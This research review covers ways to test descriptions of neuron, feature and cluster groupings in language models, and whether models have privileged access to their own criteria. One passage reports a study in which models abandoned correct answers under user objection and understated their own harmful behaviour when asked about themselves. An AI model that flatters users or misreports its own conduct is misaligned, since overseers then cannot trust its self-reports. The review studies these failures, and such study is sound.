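Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) came close to this kind of test in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, a study of MAUVE, which measures how closely machine-written text resembles human writing. MAUVE clusters the embeddings of both kinds of text and compares how each kind is spread over the clusters. Pimentel and colleagues investigated which properties of a text those clusters capture, using embeddings from GPT-2 models and, for the main comparisons, 500 k-means clusters.

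The researchers named each cluster after the most common category among its training texts, then used the clusters to predict the categories of new texts. With enough clusters, a clustering of general web pages could predict whether a Yelp review was positive or negative, but it could not predict a text's topic or author with reasonable accuracy. Clusters did predict topic or author when the researchers fitted them to a collection in which that property was a main difference between texts. Clusters of one model's embeddings can therefore group texts by different properties, depending on which texts are clustered. These results are correlations, though, and have the same weakness as held-out tests.

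The edits are more informative. Pimentel and colleagues left half of 5,000 human-written articles unchanged and altered the other half in one of several ways, then measured how differently the two halves were distributed across the clusters.

- Removing every "a", "an" and "the" made almost no difference, and less than cutting each text to a third of its length.
- Removing all stopwords (common words such as "that" and "so") made a very large difference, and so did shuffling the words.
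- Exchanging the first halves of texts between articles also had a noticeable effect, which suggests that the clusters partly reflect coherence.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the clusters capture syntax and coherence better than surface features. But they compared whole collections of texts, so their evidence about any particular cluster is indirect. If an edit moved 100 texts from cluster A to cluster B and another 100 from B to A, their measure would show no change. Tracking each text while holding the cluster centres fixed would reveal all 200 moves. Some edits also changed several things at once. For example, cutting a text to a third of its length removes content and also changes the last word, which the main experiments used for the embedding.

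### GPT-4's descriptions of neurons

Huang and colleagues tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. In one test they checked which texts activate a neuron, and in the other they changed the neuron's value to see how this affected the model's output. For the first test, they sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions with simulation scores of at least 0.8.

They read each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all the words and phrases that fit it and on nothing else. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each in a sentence, to check whether any left the neuron inactive. To find the opposite error, they searched a large collection of text for strings that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit. Even for some of the highest-scoring descriptions, the neuron was inactive on an average of about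 a third of the strings that fit (precision 0.64), and about half of the strings that activated it did not fit (recall 0.50).

Some errors show which property the description got wrong. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers ran an edit test on this one property, using pairs of sentences that differed only in an adjective, such as "a negligible impact on the economy" and "a drastic impact on the economy". The neuron's activations were similar for both, so smallness can't be what activates it. A description that mentioned the size or importance of a change would probably do better. The researchers inspected 100 descriptions with recall errors, and antonyms explained the errors in at least 6 of them.

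Another neuron, described as "days of the week", was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and the days that failed to activate it did not follow "on". The preposition may therefore matter as much as the day, but it can't be the whole explanation, because "every Wednesday evening" also activated the neuron. A two-by-two test with days and other nouns, each with and without "on", would measure both effects.

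Vague wording makes such tests harder to design. More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's descriptions contain "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". If an experimenter changes "pizza" to "pasta", it is unclear whether the text still has the named property.

For the intervention test, Huang and colleagues used tasks that GPT-2 XL solves reliably, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. They explain the method with a simpler example, in which the model has to complete "The year after 2023 is". The experimenter runs the model on a second input, "The year after 2000 is", records the neuron's value and inserts it into the run on the first input. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024. In symbols, the description passes for a base input b and a source input s if

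τ(M with a set to a(s), run on b) = τ(M run on s),

where a(s) is the neuron's value on the source input and τ picks out the relevant part of the model's output. The score is the share of 256 input pairs for which this holds.

Single neurons rarely have much effect, so the researchers grouped neurons whose descriptions name the same broad concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations. They ranked the neurons by GPT-4's score and replaced the values of the top 1 per cent, then the top 6 per cent, and so on up to whole layers. On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Only those described as responding to numbers did better than random.

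A third selection did much better than both. It took the neurons that were most active on the relevant words in the test inputs and least active on the rest. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons ranked this way accounted for 80 per cent of the layer's effect. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4, since this selection used the test inputs, but it shows that neurons with strong effects existed and that choosing neurons by their descriptions missed them.

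A neuron might respond to years exactly as described and still have no effect on the model's behaviour when overwritten, because hundreds of other neurons carry the same information. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted. This is a good reason not to use these descriptions to decide which neurons to edit, but the precision and recall errors are stronger evidence that a description misstates what activates a neuron.

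### What a feature's weights add

Later work has moved from neurons to sparse autoencoder features. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that a description written from activating texts can't specify what would change in the model if the feature were switched off. They treat each feature as two directions, one that the encoder reads from the model's activations and one that the decoder writes back. Both directions can be interpreted without any texts. Comparing the encoder direction with the model's input embeddings shows which tokens tend to activate the feature, and comparing the decoder direction with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens shows which tokens the feature promotes.

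Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if a few tokens clearly stand out from the rest. About a quarter of features in two Gemma-2 models passed when judged by the tokens they promote. That share depends on the cut-offs, which the researchers set at the median of one layer. The pattern across layers is more robust. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early features promote a coherent set of tokens, while over half do in the last layer. Coherent sets of activating tokens are instead more common in early layers than in late ones. A description based only on inputs may therefore suit an early feature but miss the main role of a late one.

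To check their predictions, they set a feature to zero on the text where it was most active and measured the change in the score of the token it promoted most. They did the same with a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of the same length. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer. Some of this difference follows from how they chose the features, since removing a vector that points towards a token will usually lower that token's score. But the experiment does show that the effect persists through the rest of the model's processing.

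Other features mainly influence which tokens the next layer's attention heads draw on. Removing one of these usually changed the predicted attention many times more than removing a comparison feature did. The texts that activate such a feature may have an obvious theme, and a description of that theme could predict well when the feature activates without mentioning its effect on attention.

### Whether the grouping itself is arbitrary

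A description that passes every edit test may still reveal little about the model. K-means always returns the number of clusters the user chose, even when the vectors form one continuous cloud. A description can then be correct about which side of the border between two clusters each item falls on, even though the model treats items on both sides alike.

A dispute about machine-written metaphors shows how easily a picture can suggest clusters. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 25 language models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and that these formed just two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 mostly newer models and 12 topics. They also analysed 2,150 time metaphors from 43 models that the original researchers had shared, although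 these were not the responses behind the published picture. Both studies clustered embeddings of finished texts, so the dispute is about how to read a clustering, not about what happens inside a model.

The original claim came from a two-dimensional plot. In the new data, such a plot captured only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation in the embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues ran three clustering methods on many more dimensions. For the shared responses, a statistical mixture model selected 42 or 44 clusters, depending on the number of dimensions; HDBSCAN found 5; and a method based on a graph of similar responses suggested 4. None of the methods selected two clusters at the main settings.

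Claude Fable 5 also read each response, without using embeddings, and recorded what the response compares time to. In the shared collection, 90.2 per cent of responses mention a river, 4.5 per cent a thief and 3.3 per cent weaving. In the new collection, 80.5 per cent mention a river and 13.6 per cent a weaver, but sculptors and pickpockets are both more common than weavers. So the responses have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, and the original paper's second cluster is not the second most common idea.

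Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the responses are concentrated and dispute only that they form two clusters. Their labels are better evidence for this than the cluster counts, because the claim was about ideas, which the labels record directly. Nine in ten responses are about rivers, so many of the 42 clusters probably differ more in wording than in metaphor. Describing several of them as "time is a river" would be right about their content but miss what separates them.

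### The number of clusters and the random start

There may be no correct number of clusters to find. The quantity that k-means minimises can always be made smaller with more clusters, so it can't settle the choice. For their mixture model, Schaeffer and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = p log n − 2 log L,

where L is the likelihood of the data under the model, p is its number of parameters and n is the number of items. The lowest value wins, so extra clusters have to improve the fit enough to justify their parameters. But for one set of time metaphors, 32, 66 and 67 clusters had nearly equal values. HDBSCAN doesn't need a number of clusters, but the user has to set a minimum size. Raising it from 5 to 50 responses lowered the median count across the 12 topics from 32.5 to 4.

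Ustaomeroglu and Qu say they used 64 clusters and 12 groups for GPT-OSS-20B because this gave enough detail for useful names while keeping the results readable. The choice of what to cluster may matter more. When they applied the same procedure to the model's raw hidden states, the cluster changed about 76 times per 100 tokens, compared with 26 times for their compressed vectors. They had trained the compression to make each vector predictable from the one before, which favours properties that change slowly. Both clusterings come from the same layer of the same model, and there is no more reason to call one the model's own than the other.

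They also measured how much the division into 12 groups depends on chance and on their settings. The table compares the published groups with those from other runs, on the same held-out tokens, using the adjusted Rand index.

| Change from the published clustering | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| None, but fitted again | 0.614 |
| Two other random starts for k-means | 0.645 and 0.612 |
| 32 or 128 clusters instead of 64 | 0.585 and 0.607 |
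| 8 or 16 groups instead of 12 | 0.544 and 0.629 |
| Compression trained again from two other starts | 0.551 and 0.489 |

Ustaomeroglu and Qu treat 0.6 as the highest agreement one can expect, since just refitting the clusters gives about that much. By that standard, changing the number of clusters does little harm. But 0.6 is not very high for someone who wants to describe the groups. If about a fifth of the tokens in twelve equal groups moved to other groups, spread evenly among them, the index would be 0.61. A description could be accurate for the published run and wrong about many of those tokens in the next.

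An experimenter can rerun the clustering from several random starts, match each cluster with its closest counterpart in the other runs, and score the reader's answers for a description against every run's assignments. A description that scores 0.85 in one run and about 0.80 in the others probably captures a grouping that recurs across runs, while one that falls to 0.50 in the others describes a grouping specific to the first run. Even good agreement between runs doesn't show that a division plays a role in the model's computation, because k-means may cut a long, uniform cloud of points in the same place every time.

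### Pushing a model towards a named cluster

More direct evidence comes from changing a model's activations and checking whether its behaviour changes. Yu and colleagues did this with clusters from a RoBERTa model trained to classify texts. For each text, they found the cluster most relevant to the prediction and subtracted the cluster's average vector from the vector that the classifier reads. This changed 44 per cent of predictions about sentiment, 46 per cent about toxicity and 9 per cent about whether one sentence follows from another. Subtracting random vectors of the same length changed under 1 per cent of predictions in each task.

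The cluster averages contain something the classifier uses, but it may only be the class itself. In the last layer, 95 per cent of the sentiment clusters came almost entirely from positive or almost entirely from negative reviews. Subtracting the average of all positive reviews might work just as well, and would be a more demanding comparison than subtracting a random vector. The experiment also doesn't test the descriptions, which ChatGPT wrote separately. When Yu and colleagues included the classifier's prediction in the prompt, ChatGPT wrote an explanation connecting the prediction to the text and the cluster, even if the prediction was wrong.

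Ustaomeroglu and Qu used their named clusters to steer GPT-OSS-20B. As the model wrote, they changed its hidden state in three small steps so that the compressed vector moved from its current cluster centre towards a chosen one. The model normally adds the numbers from 1 to 11 one by one, but briefly steering it towards the cluster "known formula retrieval" made it use n(n + 1)/2 instead. On another problem, steering towards "verification closure" made the model keep confirming its results, while steering towards "boxed choice conclusions" made it go straight to the conclusion. In these cases, the effect matched the cluster's name.

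For the sum from 1 to 61, the model used the formula however the researchers steered it. They suggest that steering can only choose between methods that are already plausible for the problem, so a failed attempt to steer the model doesn't prove that a cluster's name is wrong.

In two other cases the steering worked but the cluster's name fits poorly. Pushing the model away from "factor exponent bookkeeping" also made it use the formula for the sum to 11. That cluster was active while the model added terms one by one, which has nothing to do with exponents. In their largest test, Ustaomeroglu and Qu steered towards one cluster on 33 varied prompts, and expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" became more frequent in 30 of the answers. They describe this cluster as one for resolving ambiguity, and it belongs to the group "exploratory search and disambiguation". The increase is what one would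 expect from the group's name, but not from "spatial configuration interpretation", the name GPT-5.4 gave the cluster itself.

The 30 answers each had at least one more such expression than before, which is a lenient threshold, but 23 of them had at least three more. A useful control would be to push the model equally hard towards a cluster from another group, because any strong disturbance might make it hesitate.

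A blind test could check the cluster names. A reader would see one answer with steering and one without, then choose which of several names the researchers had steered towards. The wrong options should include names from the same group, so that recognizing the group isn't enough to choose correctly.

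## Whether a model describes its own groupings better than another model can

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found clusters of vectors in GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-5.4 named them from stretches of text. GPT-OSS-20B could have named them instead, but its names would not have been more trustworthy just because the vectors were its own. It would have looked for a common theme in the same text, as any outside model would, and GPT-5.4 would probably have done this better because it is the stronger model.

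Having made the clusters might still help a model describe them, because it computes much the same vectors when it rereads the exemplars. The information that decided the clusters is therefore present inside the model while it writes, but it may not reach the description. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that even people often invent explanations of their own behaviour.

The same problem arises when a model groups the items itself. If a user asks at the end of the conversation what the criterion was, the model can look back at the items and its assignments and find one that fits. An outside model could do the same with a copy of the conversation.

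### What a fair comparison needs

A model has privileged access if it can describe itself better than another model can from the same evidence. To test this for clusters, both models should get the same exemplars, assignments and instructions. A fresh reader should then apply both descriptions to the same held-out items. Each model should also describe the other's clusters, as in this invented example.

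| Reader's accuracy | Clusters of model A | Clusters of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions by A | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Descriptions by B | 0.74 | 0.66 |

On A's clusters, A's descriptions beat B's by 4 points, which looks like self-knowledge. But A also beats B by 4 points on B's clusters, so A is simply the better describer. If s(X,Y) is the score when X describes Y's clusters, the average advantage of describing oneself is

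½[s(A,A) − s(B,A) + s(B,B) − s(A,B)],

which is 0 here. If B had scored 0.76 on its own clusters instead of 0.66, the result would be 0.05.

Deciding what counts as the same evidence is harder. An outsider who sees ten exemplars is easier to beat than one who can study thousands of the model's choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reviews work by Song and colleagues, who set the strict standard that a model's self-report must be more reliable than anything an outsider could work out with the same amount of computation or less.

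### Following a rule and stating it

In 2023, Sherburn and colleagues tested whether a model that follows a simple rule can state it. Their dataset, ArticulateRules, has 29 kinds of rule, such as "contains a digit" or "starts with the word 'lizard'". The model gets strings of five words or numbers, each marked true or false, and has to mark a new one. In a separate task, it gets the same kind of examples and has to write down the rule.

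For each model, the researchers picked the three kinds of rule it applied best. GPT-4 stated the rule correctly in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-3 in 7 per cent and a smaller model, Curie, in 1 per cent. When the models only had to choose between two candidate rules, GPT-4 was always right and the others did no better than guessing.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 until it classified at least 95 per cent of strings correctly under ten kinds of rule, including strings altered to catch near misses. It stated none of its rules in 200 attempts. Training it on correct explanations helped very little. It still never stated seven of the ten kinds of rule, and it stated only one kind in more than 15 per cent of attempts. Training the model to answer only "True" or "False" may have weakened its ability to write anything else, but training on explanations should have restored some of that ability.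 This is good evidence that a model can apply a rule reliably without being able to state it.

GPT-4's 72 per cent is not evidence of privileged access, because the labelled examples were in the prompt. GPT-4 or any other capable model could have worked out the rule from them. The figures also come from models that are now several generations old.

A later study of GPT-4, *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), also had the model state a rule and classify objects. The researchers checked whether the stated rule would reproduce the model's choices, which is a better test of faithfulness than comparing the stated rule with the intended one. They mention that in an earlier experiment, people's descriptions were usually much less specific than the rules they seemed to follow.

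Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, removed the model's own statement altogether. One model labels texts according to a prompt, such as one asking whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model sees only the labelled texts and writes a prompt that might have produced the labels. The first model then labels new texts with the reconstructed prompt, and the researchers compare these labels with the ones it gives under the original. They measure the match by mutual information,

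I(m; m′) = Σ p(m, m′) log₂[p(m, m′)/(p(m)p(m′))],

where m and m′ are a text's labels under the two prompts and the sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. It is 0 if the two sets of labels are unrelated. If yes and no are equally common, it is 1 bit for perfect agreement and 0.53 bits for 90 per cent agreement.

Of about 1,200 concepts, the models could already pass on those that depend on a local pattern, such as a surprise ending. Stronger models may be able to pass on concepts that depend on a whole text, such as whether a story's world is coherent. For some others, including "comic voice", the trend levelled off too low for that. People agreed at least moderately well on 76 per cent of the concepts that seemed out of the models' reach, so most of these are not simply too vague to apply.

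In a check on 55 of the criteria, the average was 0.052 bits when the labelling model applied the reconstructed prompt and 0.040 bits when the model that wrote the prompt applied it. With equally common labels, that would mean agreement on about 63 and 62 per cent of texts. The difference is small, but it suggests that a model may interpret a description in a way that fits its own labels, so the labelling model should not be the one to apply it.

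### Explaining decisions and predicting behaviour

The best evidence that current models know something about their own criteria comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models, including ones from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, short descriptions of cases and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. The cases concerned matters like whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. Another model then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case that differed in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered,

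(A_with − A_without)/(1 − A_without),

where A is the predicting model's accuracy. If an explanation raises accuracy from 0.75 to 0.80, it delivers 20 per cent of the possible improvement. The models' own explanations delivered between 11 and 37 per cent.

Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less than the model's own, even when those models were stronger. This is close to the comparison needed to test for privileged access. But a different model may reach the same answer for different reasons, and an explanation that fits its own reasons will then be misleading about the first model. A stronger test would let the other model study many of the first model's answers before explaining one.

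In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer, a failure that also matters for cluster descriptions. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men.

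*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) examined how people use models' self-explanations. People predicted a model's behavior best when its explanation stated a criterion that clearly applied to the next question. Persuasive explanations without such a criterion could distract them.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, reach a much less favourable conclusion about models' self-knowledge. They measured how often 12 model versions did certain things under different conditions, such as how often each abandoned a correct answer in various exam subjects when a user objected. They then asked each model to predict its own rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

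| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |

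Given the same record, the outside model did better than the model itself. A model's answers about itself were no better than its answers about AI agents in general, which suggests that it was using general knowledge about AI systems. Comparing with the 0.35 figure is slightly unfair because averaging several models' answers removes noise, but the comparison with answers about agents in general doesn't have this problem. Newer and larger models did not describe themselves detectably better than smaller ones. The models also understated their harmful behaviour more when asked about themselves.

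These results don't contradict those of Mayne and colleagues, because the tasks differ. Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies across many situations, and models have a reason to deny some of the behaviours involved. Mayne and colleagues asked about one decision at a time. The criterion for a set of groups lies somewhere between the two, because it concerns decisions the model has just made but also has to hold for items the model has not yet seen.

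An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, reviewed in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, comes closer to such a general criterion. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person weighed five attributes of a flat, a refrigerator or some other item according to random weights that never appeared in the training text. In separate sessions, the models reported weights that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with those that drove their choices. Without this training, the original models could not guess the weights.

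So a model can sometimes report a criterion it learned only through examples. But a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70 per cent of the variation in the weights unexplained. An outsider who can collect the model's choices can also estimate the weights, as the researchers did. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have stored facts about the model's preferences, in which case the model would be recalling those facts rather than observing how it decides.

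### Training a model to describe its own features

Li and colleagues compared how well several models describe the sparse autoencoder features of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model to produce a feature's existing Neuronpedia label from the feature's direction, then tested it on 1,550 held-out features, 50 from each layer. A language model judged how closely each new description matched the existing label, and the researchers also scored the descriptions by simulation. In a further test, the trained models described whole activation vectors, which they had not seen in training. All scores are out of 100.

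| Describer | Match with existing labels | Simulation, features | Simulation, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the model itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned input | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, unaligned input | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
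| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

The model described itself better than Qwen3-8B described it, and better than a much larger Llama model did on two of the three measures. It also learned faster than Qwen. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, it reached 71 per cent of its final score for matching labels, while Qwen reached 35 per cent of its own.

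But two closely related models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, matched the labels just as well. When Li and colleagues repeated part of the study with Gemma-2-9B, the model scored 43 on its own features and its instruction-tuned version scored 57. If a separate model can do as well or better, the benefit comes from having similar activations rather than from being the same model.

The two rows for the 70B model show how much the results depend on translating activations between models. The 70B model's activation vectors are longer than the smaller model's, so it needs a linear map Π to turn the smaller model's vectors into ones it can use. In the unaligned version, Π started from random values. In the aligned version, Li and colleagues first fitted Π to minimize ‖h_E − Πh_M‖ on ordinary text, where h_M and h_E are the smaller model's and the describer's activations on the same text.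 Aligning Π raised the match with the labels by 10 points, more than the difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen. They did not try an aligned map for Qwen, so poor translation may explain some or all of its deficit.

The existing labels are another weakness, because a language model wrote them from exemplars. Li and colleagues read 100 of the descriptions that had scored zero and attributed only about 28 per cent of the failures to the describer. In 43.5 per cent, the label was vague or wrong. For example, one feature is active on phrases such as "rather than". Its label mentions computational processes, but the trained model correctly described it as phrases that indicate contrast.

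Isolated mistakes like this one may do little harm, since they don't form a pattern the describer could learn. Systematic mistakes are more serious. If the labelling model usually writes descriptions that are too broad, a describer will learn to do the same and score highly for it. Simulation depends less on individual labels, and on that measure the trained describer slightly outscored the labels, by 45.1 to 43.3. But Li and colleagues also trained the simulating model on Neuronpedia labels, so it may share some of their biases.

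Two of their other experiments don't need machine-written labels because the correct answer can be measured directly. In one, the researchers put a hint such as "Hint: A" at the end of a multiple-choice question, and the describing model had to predict whether and how Qwen3-8B's answer would change without it. Training raised Qwen's accuracy about itself from 9 to 83 per cent, while a trained Llama-3.1-8B was right about Qwen in 58 per cent of cases. Both models read the same text and neither had to interpret another model's activations, so this is better evidence of a real advantage in self-description than the feature descriptions are.

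### The dispute over privileged access

*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that models tend to describe their own internals better than other models do, but argues that this follows from the architecture and is not evidence of a special ability to observe oneself. A model's own activations are already in a form it can process, while another model needs some kind of translation. This argument fits the results of Li and colleagues, who found that describers did better the more similar their activations were to those of Llama-3.1-8B.

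The experiments in *Can LLMs Introspect?* use groups computed from a model's own hidden states, so they bear directly on latent partitions. Ji-An and colleagues had projected a model's hidden states for short sentences onto a single direction and split the results into two clusters. After seeing some sentences with their cluster labels, the model could predict the labels of new ones. Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that the model can monitor its own activations.

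The newer study repeated the task with a simple classifier that saw only the average of each sentence's word embeddings, before the model had processed them. With the same number of examples, the classifier predicted the clusters at least as well as the model did. Another version of the task used a direction that had no systematic connection with the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common answer, although the clusters still came from its own hidden states.

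These results show that success at the task doesn't require access to hidden states, though the researchers acknowledge that the model may still have used it. When properties of the text are enough to predict membership in a cluster, an outsider who wants to describe the cluster can find them too.

Defenders of privileged access can reply that a translation advantage is still useful, because researchers can benefit from more accurate descriptions that take fewer training examples, whether or not this counts as introspection. They can also point to results that are hard to explain as imitation of the training labels. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if part of the input were removed. The labels came from the model as it was before training, and although a penalty discouraged the model from changing its behaviour,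 its behaviour still shifted a little.

Where the old and new behaviour differed, the trained model's explanations matched the new behaviour in 79 per cent of cases for questions with hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements and 63 per cent for refusals. A model that had only memorised the training answers would have described its old behaviour. The effect depends on the penalty that keeps the model close to the one that supplied the labels. Without it, the explanations matched the old behaviour better. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training changed that behaviour, and the models still partly described their earlier behaviour.

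Guo and colleagues also replaced some of the model's activations with activations from another input. Replacements that affected the answer had a similar effect on the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The answer and the explanation therefore seem to rely on much of the same computation.

A simpler explanation is that the model works out how it would answer the changed question and then reports the result. *Can LLMs Introspect?* makes this point about an earlier study by Binder and colleagues, in which models learned to predict their own answers better than other models could. Self-simulation is a form of privileged access, because an outsider can't run the model internally. But it is of limited use for describing clusters, since a model can predict where it would put an item by deciding where to put it, without having any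 general criterion to state.

Barez and colleagues review evidence on both sides. In favour, they cite experiments in which models sometimes detected a concept that researchers had inserted into their activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* replicated this with open models but found that the models often gave the same report when only the prompt pushed them towards a concept. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. Barez and colleagues also note that researchers who train a model to explain activations usually start from a copy of the model being explained, because this tends to work better.

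Song and colleagues found evidence against privileged access. In their tests, models judged their own sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, no better than they judged that of other models. Some of the positive results also come from weak tests. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that for some tasks, a description of a model's activations added nothing to what the describer could learn from the model's input. This objection doesn't apply to the feature descriptions of Li and colleagues, because their describers received a direction without any text.

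Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems right. For internal features, the evidence supports having the model or a closely related one write the descriptions, then testing them like any other descriptions. For clusters described from exemplars, there is no good reason to prefer the model itself over another model.

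### When the model does the sorting

Most of these studies deal with features or with categories that the researchers set. Wang, Ren and Wilson (2025), in *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models*, had models form the groups. They generated points around random centres, so they knew the correct groups. They then wrote the points into a prompt as plain numbers, gave the number of clusters, and told the model to output only a cluster label for each point.

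With three clusters of points in three dimensions, GPT-4o put 78 per cent of points in the right cluster when the data contained many extreme values, while k-means put 68 per cent in the right one. When extreme values were rare, both got 96 or 97 per cent right. GPT-4o must therefore have done something other than k-means, but we can't tell what it did from its labels.

The researchers also looked at attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier part of the input as it processes the next, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the middle layers, the model gave more weight to earlier points from the same cluster as the point it was processing. An algorithm that grouped the points by these weights was right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the labels the model wrote. The 85 per cent is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best layer, but it suggests that the model represented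 more of the structure than its answers showed.

A model that sorts items can therefore group them one way in its written assignments and another way in its activations. Its stated criterion might be accurate for only one of these groupings, so the experimenter has to decide in advance which one it should describe. Wang, Ren and Wilson did not ask the models to state a criterion.

### A direct test for self-made groups

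For the written assignments, a direct test has four steps:

1. The model sorts a first batch of items into groups with neutral names, such as A, B and C.
2. It states the criterion for each group.
3. In a fresh session, it sorts new items. It sees the first batch with the assignments, so that it knows which group is which, but it does not see its statement.
4. An outside reader, who sees only the statement and the new items, predicts the choices the model made in step 3.

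An outside model also writes a statement from the first batch and its assignments, and the same reader uses this statement to make a second set of predictions. If the model's own statement leads to better predictions, that is evidence of privileged access. The models should then swap roles, in case one of them is the better writer.

The test fails if the model sees its own statement in step 3, because it may start to follow the statement. Suppose a model has sorted letters by how formal they are but says that group A contains legal complaints. In a fresh session without the statement, it still sorts by formality, and the reader predicts 62 of 100 choices correctly. With the statement in the prompt, it sorts by subject, and the reader predicts 95 correctly. The score rises because the model sorts the second batch according to the statement, even though the statement still misdescribes how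 it sorted the first. GoalEx deliberately sorts texts according to stated descriptions.

The statement can also enter the new session less obviously, through a summary of earlier conversations that a chat system carries over, or through a group name such as "complaints", which is itself a short statement. It is also best to record the first batch's assignments before asking for the criterion, so that the model can't change them to fit it.

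The model may infer a new rule from the labelled examples in step 3 instead of using its original one. An alternative is to give it the old and new items together, without any assignments, and let it sort them all again. The old items in each new group then show which old group it corresponds to. This version is closer to the original task, but the new items may change how the model groups the old ones. If the groups are very different, the statement has no stable grouping to describe.

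It therefore helps to run step 3 twice. Suppose two fresh sessions agree on 168 of 200 new items, or 84 per cent, so the model's choices are fairly repeatable. The reader correctly predicts 158 of the first session's choices with the model's own statement and 140 with the outsider's. If the reader got 30 items right only with the model's own statement and 12 only with the outsider's, the difference is (30 − 12)/√(30 + 12), or about 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. This would still be a result for only one set of groups, and a general claim about the model would need many sets.

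No published study appears to have run this whole test on groups that a model made itself. Several have run parts of it.

| Study | Who set the criterion | Who stated it | What the statement had to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherburn and colleagues | The researchers | The model | The rule, or the model's choices if it followed another |
| *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* | The researchers | The model | The model's own choices |
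| Spangher and colleagues | The researchers | A second model | The first model's labels for new texts |
| Mayne and colleagues | The model, within set categories | The model | The model's answers to similar cases |

Mayne and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model describes its own groupings better than another model can. In their experiment, an outside reader uses a model's explanation to predict its later choices, and the researchers compare that explanation with those from other models. However, each explanation covers only one decision, and the researchers chose the two possible answers. To test self-made groups, the experiment would have to let the model form the categories and state one criterion for all its decisions. This would take few resources with current models.
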